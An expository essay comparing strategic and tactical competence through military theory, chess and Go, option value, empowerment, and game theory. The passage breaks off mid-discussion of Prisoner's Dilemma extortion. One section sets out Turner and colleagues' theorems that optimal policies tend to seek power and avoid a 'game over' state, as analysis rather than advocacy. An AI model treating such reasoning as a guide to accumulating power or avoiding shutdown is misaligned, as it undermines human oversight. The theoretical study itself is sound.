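# Whether strategic and tactical competence can come apart in capable agents

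## What do "strategic" and "tactical" competence mean?

Strategic and tactical competence are two kinds of skill an agent can use in a conflict with other agents. The agent may be a chess player, a general, an army, a game-playing program or an AI system that runs on a language model. Tactical competence is skill at modelling a bounded conflict and finding the moves that win it. Strategic competence is skill at judging how an action changes which futures remain reachable, for oneself and for others, and what those futures are worth. Strong agents usually have a good deal of both, which makes the two easy to confuse. It is not obvious whether a capable agent can have one without the other, and in particular whether a strong strategist can make a catastrophic tactical error.

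In a hypothetical chess game, White has outplayed Black for thirty moves and has more space, better pieces and a safe plan for winning. One white rook guards the first rank, where the white king stands behind three pawns that have never moved. White moves that rook up to the seventh rank, where rooks usually do the most damage. Black then moves a rook down to the first rank and gives checkmate, because White's own pawns block the king's escape. White may have shown excellent long-term judgement throughout the game, but missed a threat that was one move deep.

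### From the battlefield to the board

Both terms come from the military. In *On War*, the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz argued that a commander has two different jobs because a war consists of many combats, each complete in itself. Tactics, in his terms, is conducting each combat, and strategy is combining the combats to achieve the object of the war. He held that a single combat extends in space as far as one person's command and lasts until its crisis has passed. In an 1809 note quoted in Military Strategy Magazine, he wrote that strategy chooses intermediate goals that connect tactical success to the war's aim.

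Clausewitz's example of a march shows how closely strategic and tactical decisions can be connected. Ordering a column down one bank of a river is strategic, since it expresses an intention to fight on that bank if there is a fight. Sending the column along the ridge rather than the valley road is tactical, since it concerns how the troops will fight in the combat they expect. The soldiers carry out both orders in the same march. Clausewitz conceded that some cases are borderline, such as preparations to cross a river at several points, but he did not think they undermined the distinction.

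Later writers drew the line between strategy and tactics in different places. *The Meaning of Strategy, Part II*, a 2018 history by the British scholar of war Lawrence Freedman, traces these changes through the nineteenth century. Dietrich von Bülow called operations out of the enemy's sight strategy and those within it tactics. In 1856 Patrick McDougall, superintendent of studies at Britain's Royal Military College, kept the division but called it arbitrary, because both branches try to put a superior body of troops in the right position at the right time. After the First World War Basil Liddell Hart tied strategy to policy. In *Strategy in Theory; Strategy in Practice*, the historian Hew Strachan complains that people now confuse Clausewitz's meaning of strategy, the use of battle for the purposes of the war, with the modern one, the use of war for the purposes of policy. The scale of what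 counts as "strategic" therefore depends on who is deciding, since a campaign is the whole for a colonel but part of something larger for a prime minister.

Chess players borrowed the two terms and changed their meanings slightly. Winter's *Chess Strategy and Tactics* collects their definitions and traces them to printed sources. Max Euwe, a former world champion, wrote in 1937 that strategy is the abstract work of setting aims and forming plans, while tactics is the concrete work of carrying them out. Gerald Abrahams wrote that a player needs tactics when the position calls for action and strategy when it doesn't. He added that the two rarely occur in isolation and that strategy is latent in most good tactical play. Josef Krejcik denied in 1913 that chess contained any strategy.

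Players often repeat Richard Teichmann's remark that chess is 99% tactics, which Winter traces to a 1930 book whose author thought it a slight exaggeration. The remark is easy to overinterpret. The American grandmaster Reuben Fine, who agreed with Teichmann, was saying that the last blunder decides games between players of equal strength. Exeter Chess Club's *Strategy and Tactics* quotes him on the matches between Euwe and Alexander Alekhine, where both men built their positions strategically, yet almost every result depended on a combination that one saw and the other missed. This is Fine's impression rather than a count, and even if it is accurate, we would expect the same pattern whenever two players are about equally good at strategy, because only tactical skill is left to separate them.

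### Three contrasts in one pair of words

Farnam Street's *Are tactics the same thing as strategy?* (2013) quotes a passage from Bruce Pandolfini's chess guide that describes tactics as local, short-term and specific, and strategy as overall, long-term and general. The passage draws three contrasts: part against whole, short horizon against long, and concrete moves against abstract plans. These often line up, which is why one pair of words can cover all three, but they don't have to.

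The ladder in the board game Go should count as strategic if the test is how far ahead a player must look, but it is clearly tactical if the test is concreteness, since a player only has to work out the sequence of moves. Go players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture, the defender adds a stone to escape, and they repeat this in a zigzag across the board until the defender hits the edge or reaches a friendly stone. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of how to defeat strong Go programs, describes the ladder as often the first tactic a beginner learns, and as virtually unbranching, often dozens of moves long, and capable of deciding the game.

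The number of moves in a line is a poor guide to its difficulty. A forced line of forty moves with one sensible choice at each step contains forty positions to check, while four moves with thirty choices at each step lead to 30⁴, or 810,000, final positions. Chessprogramming wiki's *Tactics* describes the search trees of highly tactical chess positions as narrow and deep, because checks and recaptures often leave a single reply.

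A short, concrete move that needs little calculation can also be strategic. For example, a single pawn push that locks the centre changes what both sides can do for the rest of the game.

In *Recovering the divide*, Mackay and Zundel reviewed how management research uses "strategy" and "tactics". They found that the dominant account treats strategy as formal, planned ends and tactics as the subordinate means, and they link this account to well-known problems in putting strategies into practice.

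So the definitions at the start don't depend on horizon or abstraction. A long forced sequence is tactical if it belongs to a bounded conflict, and even a single quiet move is strategic if the question is what it leaves possible. "Reachable futures" are the later states that an agent can still bring about after an action, given what the other agents can do. There are several formal measures of that set. A "local contest" is a part of a larger game that someone treats as a whole game with its own winner, such as the battle of Sedan in 1870. In his 2014 lecture *Strategy and Decisive Battle*, Freedman recalls that the Germans beat the French army comprehensively there but could not conclude the war, because a new French government vowed to fight on.

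Setting the boundaries of a local contest also takes skill. A life-and-death problem in Go asks whether one group of stones can survive. Programs that solve these problems search only a marked zone of the board, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that marking the zone requires Go knowledge and human intervention. In a ladder, where one player chases a group diagonally across the board, a stone on the far side can let the group escape. If that stone is outside the zone, flawless calculation inside the zone gives the wrong answer. This counts as a tactical failure because modelling a conflict includes setting its boundaries correctly.

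### A small game tree

A game tree is the branching diagram of all moves and replies from a position. Lookahead means working through these moves and replies to some depth before choosing a move. The whole tree of a serious game is too large to search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal Go positions at about 10¹⁷⁰, with roughly 250 moves to choose from at each turn. Where lookahead stops, the player needs an evaluation, which is an estimate of how good a position is without playing it out. The 2017 program AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network's estimate of the probability of winning. Handwritten evaluation formulas had worked in chess but failed in Go, where influence, territory and the survival of a group depend on context across the board.

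To use White's rook move as an example, suppose White has three moves and Black has two replies to each. The numbers are invented and represent White's chance of winning.

| White's move | Evaluation before Black replies | After Black's weaker reply | After Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook to the seventh rank | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 (checkmate) |
| Pawn forward, giving the king an escape square | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
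| Bishop takes a pawn, letting Black's pieces out | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The continuation value of a position is what it is worth given the play that follows it. If Black always finds the best reply, each white move is worth the lower of its two outcomes, and White's position is worth the best of those:

V = max over White's moves of (min over Black's replies) = max(0, 0.70, 0.30) = 0.70

The phrase "given the play that follows" matters because the rook move's value depends on how often Black overlooks the checkmate. If Black overlooks it half the time, the rook move is worth 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48. The rook move would match even the pawn move's worst case only if Black overlooked the checkmate roughly three times in four.

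A player with a good sense of what positions are usually worth, but who does not check replies, would go by the first column of numbers, move White's rook and lose. Another player might check every reply but judge positions only by counting pieces. This player would see the checkmate and take the pawn instead, because being a pawn up looks good after either reply. White's chances would then fall from 0.70 to 0.30, and the mistake may go unnoticed for twenty moves.

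Three more terms apply to this tree. A blunder is a single choice that loses a large part of a position's value. Both players make one here, and the two blunders lose 0.70 and 0.40. A trap is a position, reached by a player's own bad move, in which the opponent has a short forced win. The position after the rook move is a trap. A critical decision is one where a wrong move turns a won position into a lost one, and White's choice is an example.

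Lookahead and evaluation are mechanisms, and each can contribute to both tactical and strategic competence. A program that could search the whole game tree would make perfect strategic choices without any evaluation. A player who recognises a back-rank checkmate at a glance has solved a tactical problem without looking ahead. Chess programmers nevertheless come close to equating lookahead with tactical skill and evaluation with strategic skill. On the Chessprogramming wiki's account, search covers tactics, while positional evaluation and strategic knowledge steer the program towards positions where its search can win. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of recent chess research, sensibly lists calculation, long-range planning and evaluation separately.

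### How far one skill depends on the other

Strategic and tactical competence may not be separable skills, even though they have different names. Clausewitz thought it an error to credit strategic combinations with "a power independent of tactical results", and he held that strategy requires a good knowledge of the possible results of battle. Freedman (2024), in *In praise of tactics*, objects to using "tactical" as a slight. He argues that strategy may be the more cerebral activity, but tactics is how people actually engage with each other: "We look forward strategically but move forward tactically." He also observes that political leaders, such as Liz Truss, like to blame their failures on tactical missteps rather than on their grand visions. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a defeated strategist says the plan was sound.

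Colin Gray, another theorist of strategy, argues in an essay for Military Strategy Magazine that anyone can check tactics today, whereas strategy can be verified only by its later consequences. A strategic mistake may therefore take years to show, while a tactical one may kill you today. Gray considers even the missiles that governments call strategic to be tactical in their action and strategic in what follows from it. Strategic accomplishment can only result from success in tactics and in operations, the level between tactics and strategy.

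If Freedman and Gray are both right about how results come about, a record of wins and losses alone cannot measure strategic skill, because every win also depends on somebody's tactics. But strategic judgement can sometimes be assessed before the outcome is known. The delay Gray describes arises partly because nobody can rerun a war from the same position. In a chess endgame that computers have solved, an examiner can immediately check a player's judgement of a position against the solution, whatever happens afterwards.

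Some of the dependence is harder to remove. A strategist who cannot tell who would win a fight cannot evaluate a plan that leads to one. In the tree, the value at the top is only as accurate as the values below it. But predicting the result of a fight is easier than finding the moves that win it, much as a football manager can know which side will win without being able to play. This gap allows the two skills to separate, and its size probably varies by domain.

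### Three meanings of "come apart"

People who say that the two skills come apart may be making any of three claims:

1. Unequal skill: one agent is markedly better at one than at the other.
2. Double dissociation: one agent has tactical skill without strategic skill, and another has strategic skill without tactical skill.
3. Statistical independence: across some population of agents, knowing how good an agent is at one tells you nothing about how good it is at the other.

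Showing unequal skill requires only one agent, but its scores on the different skills must be comparable. In an early attempt, van Reek, Uiterwijk and van den Herik (1998) tested three chess programs on 24 positions that called for short-term tactics, medium-range positional play or long-term strategy. The program M-Chess 7 got perfect scores on tactics and positional play but 73% on strategy. This gap may reflect unequal skill, or the strategy positions may have been harder, in which case a human master would also have scored lower on them. To rule out the second explanation, a tester needs a reference group that took the same test, or a common unit such as how much each decision reduced the chance of winning.

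In a double dissociation, agent A beats agent B on tactics, but B beats A on strategy. This refutes the view that a single ability underlies both scores, however hard either test is, provided both agents take the same tests and there are enough items to exclude luck. If scores on both tests rose with a single ability, A's higher tactics score would mean that A had more of it, so A could not score below B on strategy except by luck. Showing that each agent has one competence without the other also requires each to do badly on the test where the other does well.

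Independence is a much stronger claim, and neither kind of evidence above comes close to establishing it. Height and weight are correlated, even though some tall people are light and some short people are heavy. A test of independence needs many agents from a stated population, because the result can depend on the population. Among everyone who has played chess, practice probably improves both skills, which makes them correlated. Grandmasters earn their title by their overall results, so one who is weak at one skill has to be strong at the other. That selection alone can lower the correlation or even make it negative.

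All three claims also require tests that measure the right thing. Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that choosing a strong move does not prove strategic planning, and that weak play over a full game does not show that every component is missing. Of the 84 groups of studies in their survey, 63 covered move choice and only 17 covered planning. They cite a 2024 system by Ruoss and colleagues that plays at grandmaster level with no explicit search. Testers can assess strategic competence better if they ask the agent what a position is worth and what options it leaves open before asking for a move.

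A single catastrophic error can happen without any of the three. An agent that gets 999 tactical decisions in 1,000 right is tactically superb by most standards. But if its errors are independent, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one over 1,000 decisions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). White's fatal rook move, taken alone, is as consistent with a rare lapse as with a lasting weakness.

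## How can one model what an action does to the set of reachable futures?

An action has a payoff in the local contest and also changes what the agent can do afterwards. One can model this second effect with only one agent, two options and some uncertainty.

Suppose an agent can commit irreversibly to A or B. A yields 20 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 10. B always yields 9. The agent can also wait, which reduces its payoff by 1 but lets it learn what A would yield before choosing.

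On immediate payoff, A scores 10, B scores 9 and waiting scores −1, because it costs something and wins nothing. But an agent that waits will take A if A turns out to pay 20, and B if it doesn't:

value of waiting = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 9 − 1 = 13.5

So the action with the worst local score is the best one overall. The advantage comes entirely from being able to act on the news. If A yielded 11 or 9, its average would still be 10, but the agent would never have a reason to prefer B after hearing the news. Waiting would then be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 9 − 1 = 9, and the agent should take A at once. In the original example, the agent should also take A at once if waiting lowers the payoff by more than 4.5. An agent that always keeps its options open is a poor strategist, because it gives up value for options it will never use.

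### The value of waiting to learn

Environmental economists formalised this reasoning for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). A planner decides in each of two periods whether to preserve or develop a tract of land. Development is permanent, and the planner doesn't learn the future benefits of either choice until the start of the second period.

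Write B(0) for the second-period benefit of undeveloped land and B(1) for that of developed land. A planner who preserves the land now and decides after the news can expect E[max(B(0), B(1))], where E is the average over what the news might be. Some planners plug in average benefits from the start, as Fisher admits that he and generations of cost-benefit analysts have done. They expect only max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)]). Quasi-option value is the difference:

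quasi-option value = E[max(B(0), B(1))] − max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)])

It is never negative, because choosing after the news arrives is on average at least as good as choosing before. It also doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk. In the example with A and B, it is 14.5 − 10 = 4.5.

The OECD stresses in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that uncertainty and irreversibility change the decision rule only if the planner also has an opportunity to learn. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, says that some of the standard conclusions need modifying when the planner can develop any fraction of a piece of land instead of all or none of it. This matters for conflicts, where agents often commit themselves by degrees.

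Fisher also argues that quasi-option value is formally equivalent to the value of being able to postpone a decision, a measure that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment. But his algebra holds only if waiting would be the better choice even without any news, and in the example it wouldn't be. An agent that could learn nothing would take A immediately for 10, since waiting would leave it with 9. Being able to postpone is therefore worth 13.5 − 10 = 3.5, while the news is worth 13.5 − 9 = 4.5 to an agent that will wait anyway. The 3.5 is the right figure for judging whether to wait, because it compares waiting with the best alternative.

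More importantly, the model assumes that nobody else acts while the planner waits. Suppose a rival learns A's value at the same moment and chooses first. If A is worth 20, the rival takes it and leaves B, worth 9. If A is worth 0, the rival takes B and leaves A, worth 0. Waiting is now worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 3.5, and the planner should have taken A at the start.

### Preferring a larger menu

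Arrow and Fisher's planner assigns a probability to each possible benefit. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started instead from a person's choices. The person first picks a menu of options, which Kreps calls an "opportunity set", and later picks one item from it, as when choosing a restaurant and then a meal. The person has a preference for flexibility if they consider every menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.

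Someone who knows exactly what they will want tomorrow should value a menu only by its best item. If they will want tea, a menu with tea and coffee is worth no more to them than a menu with only tea. Kreps allowed the combined menu to be strictly better than either single-drink menu, which makes sense if the person is unsure of their future tastes.

For example, suppose that tomorrow the person is equally likely to value tea at 10 and coffee at 4, or tea at 4 and coffee at 10. A menu with only tea or only coffee is worth 7 on average. A menu with both is worth 10, because the person will always pick the preferred drink. Adding water, which is worth 3 in either case, makes a third option reachable but leaves the value at 10, because the person would never choose it.

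In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) extended this model. They showed that a person's ranking of a richer collection of menus determines an essentially unique set of possible future tastes. They also let the person prefer commitment in some circumstances, as someone on a diet may prefer a menu without dessert. They note that Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies. That reading suits strategy well, since a general can value room to manoeuvre without being able to list the emergencies that might require it.

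A representation theorem shows that an agent's choices fit some coherent set of beliefs about the future, but it does not test whether those beliefs are right. A general who consistently values a road that leads nowhere can satisfy all of Kreps's conditions. Kreps's model can therefore describe an agent's strategic judgement, but grading that judgement requires an independent estimate of what the options are worth.

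### Counting reachable states

Empowerment is a measure of options that needs no payoffs or preferences. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), define it as the largest amount of information that an agent's next n actions can carry to its own sensors:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading after them, and p(a) is a probability distribution over action sequences. I(A; S) is the mutual information between A and S, which measures, in bits, how much an observer could learn about the actions from the reading. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable states has one bit. If the world is deterministic and the sensors report its full state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number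 of states the agent can reach in n steps.

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on an infinite grid that can step in four directions or stay where it is. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 cells after one step and 61 after five. Its five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. A fixed box on the grid blocks some routes and lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 cells. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of agent position and box position counts as a separate state. If the agent can't sense the box, its empowerment returns to 5.93 bits wherever it stands. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) put it, empowerment measures both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control.

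Empowerment handles some threats well. Klyubin and colleagues suggest adding a predator to the grid by assuming that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead, so its empowerment drops to zero. White's fatal rook move in the chess example also scores zero, since a checkmated player has no moves left.

Board games also gave Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv part of their motivation. Their companion paper, *Empowerment*, describes the discovery of "mobility", the number of moves available to a player, as a breakthrough in Othello strategy. They recommend higher mobility only when everything else is equal, which is rare in a conflict. A chess player with forty legal moves that all lose has log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, of one-step empowerment, while a player whose only legal move gives checkmate has none. In a similar example from the companion paper, an agent that lives in the dark can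 produce a flash that it can see, and the flash adds to its empowerment whether or not it is useful.

### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put goals back into the measure without picking a particular one. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number. V*(s, R) is the most reward under reward function R that an agent could expect to collect from state s onwards. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

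Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a range of goals. They write it in capitals to separate it from the everyday word:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, R) − R(s)]

E is now an average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The factor in front converts the total over time into an average per step.

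Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states it can expect 3/4, and with k states k/(k + 1). Each extra option therefore adds less than the one before it, with the second adding about 0.17 and the tenth less than 0.01.

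"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, provided the branch with more options contains a copy of the smaller branch. If a reward function makes the smaller branch strictly better, swapping the rewards of that branch's states with those of their copies makes the larger branch strictly better. Each reward function that favours the smaller branch is thus paired with one that favours the larger, so the smaller branch can't be better more often. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leads to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Survival is therefore optimal for most reward functions when the agent cares about its long-run average reward, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's own score.

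The optimal move can lead to a state with less POWER than the alternative. Turner and colleagues construct a case with random rewards in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER is an average of how much an agent could gain, whereas the probability of being optimal is how often a move is best.

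"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also criticises empowerment. Empowerment depends on a chosen number of steps, n, and in one of the paper's small examples its value keeps changing depending on whether n is odd or even. In another, two states have equal empowerment although only one lets the agent pursue an early reward and a later one independently. The criticism is fair, but POWER also depends on an arbitrary input, the distribution of reward functions. If that distribution puts all its weight on a goal that only a dead end satisfies, the dead end has the highest POWER.

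The original theorems also cover only optimal behavior in finite environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

Applying the different measures to the choice between A, B and waiting shows how much they disagree:

| Measure | Commit to A | Commit to B | Wait |
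|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate payoff | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Value including the later choice | 10 | 9 | 13.5 |
| One-step empowerment afterwards | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER afterwards, uniform random rewards | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Raising the penalty for waiting from 1 to 100 would not change the bottom two rows, because empowerment and POWER describe the position an agent ends up in, not the penalties for getting there or the agent's actual goal. They are useful when the goal is unknown, for example when a player wants to know how much freedom a move leaves an opponent with unclear aims. An agent that knows its goal should use the second row if it can calculate it.

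### When fewer options win

In all of these models except Dekel and colleagues', an extra option never makes an agent worse off, because the agent can decline to use it. That reasoning fails when other agents respond to what the agent can do.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asks which of two dynamite trucks backs up when they meet on a road wide enough for only one. He argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

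The game of Chicken has the same structure as the meeting of the trucks. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the following version, the first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver who visibly removes the steering wheel can no longer swerve. The other driver then gets 2 for swerving or 0 for crashing, so they will swerve. The driver without a steering wheel gets 4, the best result in the game.

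Removing the steering wheel limits the outcomes the other driver can reach. That driver could previously have ended up with a payoff of 3 or 4 and now can't get more than 2. Counting moves misses this, because the other driver can still swerve or go straight. It also makes the act look like a bad one, because the driver who removed the wheel had two options and now has one. This is why the definition of strategic competence includes the futures that remain reachable for others. Schelling calls such commitments tactics, but removing the wheel is strategic as the term is used here.

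Commitment works only under certain conditions. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would leave him a gain of less than $4,000, which the forfeit would wipe out, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller must know about the bet. If he doesn't, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The commitment also fails if the seller pays the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

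Another danger is that both sides commit at once. Schelling imagines people bargaining by letter, where each signs a final offer before the other's arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible offers, and there is no sale. This risk can be roughly quantified in Chicken. Let q be the chance that the other driver has already removed the steering wheel unseen, and assume that two drivers who can both still swerve will do so. Removing one's own wheel has an expected value of 4(1 − q), since the result is 0 if both drivers have done it. Keeping it has an expected value of 2q + 3(1 − q), if one finds out whether the other driver has committed in time to swerve. Committing is therefore better only when q is below 1/3.

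A model of reachable futures therefore has to include what other agents can do, what they know, and what they expect. The formal measures above don't yet do this. Turner and colleagues say they do not formally understand when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower other agents. They cite experiments on two-player games by Guckelsberger and colleagues, in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved like an adversary and one that maximised it was helpful. So measuring another agent's options is informative, although in Chicken it would miss the effect of the missing steering wheel unless the measure also included the payoffs.

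### Would an ideal agent have two skills?

Backward induction solves a game from its end. The solver records the result of every final position, then works back one move at a time to the start, giving each position the value of the best move for the player whose turn it is. The value of 13.5 for waiting and White's value of 0.70 in the chess example both come from small versions of this calculation. For waiting, the calculation finds the best choice after each possible piece of news, averages the results and subtracts the cost.

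In a finite game where the players move in turn, see everything and have opposed interests, backward induction gives every position exactly one value. A perfect solver rejects both White's rook move and the greedy bishop capture because in each case another move has a higher value. It doesn't need separate procedures for finding forced checkmates and judging quiet positions, or a boundary around a local contest. The optimal value function in Turner and colleagues' work likewise gives each state one number per goal. One could conclude that "tactical" and "strategic" are only labels for two places where weaker players go wrong.

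The argument is correct for games of this kind, but it doesn't extend to all conflicts. In Chicken the drivers choose at the same time, and the game has three equilibria, which are pairs of plans from which neither driver gains by deviating alone. The row driver gets 2 in the equilibrium where only he swerves, 4 where only the other driver swerves, and about 2.67 on average where each swerves at random two times in three. Even with unlimited computation, a driver can't calculate which equilibrium the other expects, and similar problems arise when the same players meet repeatedly. An agent could calculate perfectly and still misjudge what others expect of it, so even an ideal agent would need at least this part of strategic competence.

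Backward induction solves some games in principle, but no real agent can carry out the calculation for games as large as chess or Go. Real agents have to combine limited lookahead with rough evaluation, and these go wrong in different places, as the two blunders in the chess example show. The distinction between strategic and tactical competence therefore still applies to every real agent, even though a perfect player would be equally good at both.

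In the ideal case, an agent makes no errors, so there is no gap between its strategic and tactical skill, but this doesn't imply anything about the gap before the agent reaches that limit. For example, an agent might reduce its error rate from 1% to 0.01% on tactical decisions and from 10% to 5% on strategic ones. It would be better at both, but its strategic error rate would go from 10 times its tactical error rate to 500 times.

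Limited computation also changes which futures count as reachable. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an astronomically large number of actions. Going left makes two end states easy to reach. Going right makes three available, but two of them each require one exact action that an agent exploring at random would almost certainly never find. If each end state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a perfect agent averages 3/4 by going right and 2/3 by going left. An agent that doesn't know the two special actions averages only 1/2 on the right, so it should go left.

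A forced win that a player cannot find is unreachable for that player in the same sense. A chess player who calculates badly may be right to avoid a complicated position that is winning with perfect play. An examiner who compares that choice with perfect play would count it as a strategic error, even though the player correctly judged which futures they could reach.

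## Can an agent win its local contests and still lose overall?

An agent can go unbeaten in a tournament and still finish with half as many points as the opponents it beat. The standard example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none.

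Game theorists call any complete rule for playing a game a "strategy", even if it involves no strategic judgement, so "rule" is clearer here. Always-defect defects in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. When the two meet for 200 rounds, always-defect gets 5 points in the first round and each player gets 1 point in each of the other 199, so always-defect wins 204 to 199. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 600 points each.

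| Points over 200 rounds | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat | Average in an evenly split population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 200 | 204 | 202 |
| Tit-for-tat | 199 | 600 | 399.5 |

Always-defect never loses a match in this population and tit-for-tat never wins one, but tit-for-tat scores nearly twice as many points. Even against a single tit-for-tat player, an agent that always defects wins with 204 points, while one that always cooperates draws with 600.

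The defector wins the first round 5–0, but how much this lowers its total score depends on whether the players can return to mutual cooperation. If an agent defects once against tit-for-tat and cooperates from the second round on, it gets 5, then 0 when tit-for-tat retaliates, then 3 in each of the remaining 198 rounds. Its total is 599, one point less than if it had never defected. Another opponent, Grim, cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Against Grim, an agent that defects in the first round can get at most 204, which is 396 points less than if it had never defected.

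### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of this game. In the first, 14 submitted programs and one that moved at random each played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. The second had 62 entries, all from people who knew the results of the first. Tit-for-tat had the highest total score both times.

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournament without outscoring a single opponent. The gap between two players' scores changes only when one defects and the other cooperates. Tit-for-tat loses the first such round in a match, then alternates between winning and losing them, so it finishes every match either level or 5 points behind. If Axelrod had ranked strategies by matches won, tit-for-tat would have come joint last.

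Tit-for-tat is not the best rule in general, because a rule's ranking depends on which other rules enter. In *A new preprint* (2025), the mathematician Vincent Knight describes a much larger tournament with every available rule, in which the best entry from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th. Almost all of the top 15 had learned to play by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. His advice includes being nice when games are long, but also being "a little envious". Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 rules across thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

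### Extortion

Always defecting wins matches but gives the opponent no reason to cooperate. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found rules that win matches while also giving the opponent a reason to cooperate.

Their rules look only at the previous round. Such a rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating: p₁ after both players cooperated, p₂ after only the opponent defected, p₃ after only the player itself defected, and p₄ after both defected. Player X uses an extortion rule if its probabilities satisfy

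(p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄) = φ[(S_X − P) − χ(S_Y − P)]

S_X = (3, 0, 5, 1) and S_Y = (3, 5, 0, 1) list the two players' payoffs for each of the four outcomes. P is the payoff for mutual defection, here 1, and is subtracted from every entry. χ is the extortion factor, and φ is a positive number small enough to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1.

Each entry on the left is X's chance of cooperating in the next round, minus 1 if X cooperated in this one. Over a long match these entries must average zero, because X's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The right-hand side must then average zero too. If s_X and s_Y are the players' average scores per round, this means

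s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1)

whatever Y does. X's gain over mutual defection is always χ times Y's gain.

With a factor of 3 and a middling φ, X's probabilities are 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so X averages 3.73 and Y averages 1.91. If Y always defects, both average 1. Y therefore does better by cooperating, even though X gains three points for every point Y gains. Tit-for-tat is the special case with a factor of 1, where both sides gain equally.

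Extortion can be good strategy. Against an opponent that only adjusts its play to raise its own score, X wins the match and also earns more than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson suggest that X can then set its rule and stop paying attention. Like Schelling's bargainers, X gains from being unable to respond. But X controls only the relation between the two scores, while their level depends on Y. If Y understands that it is being extorted and refuses to cooperate, both get 1 point, and X has to decide whether to lower its demand.

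Extortioners also do badly against each other. If both use a factor of 3, each player's gain over 1 must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Evolutionary game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak raised this problem in a comment published with *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an exchange on the website Edge. When a strategy succeeds in a population, it becomes more common, so players using it meet each other more often.

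Stewart and Plotkin (2012), in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered rules of this type in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's. They included an extortioner, EXTORT-2, with a factor of 2, and a generous rule, ZDGTFT-2, which enforces s_X − 3 = 2(s_Y − 3). If the players score below the 3 points from mutual cooperation, the generous player falls short by twice as much as its opponent.

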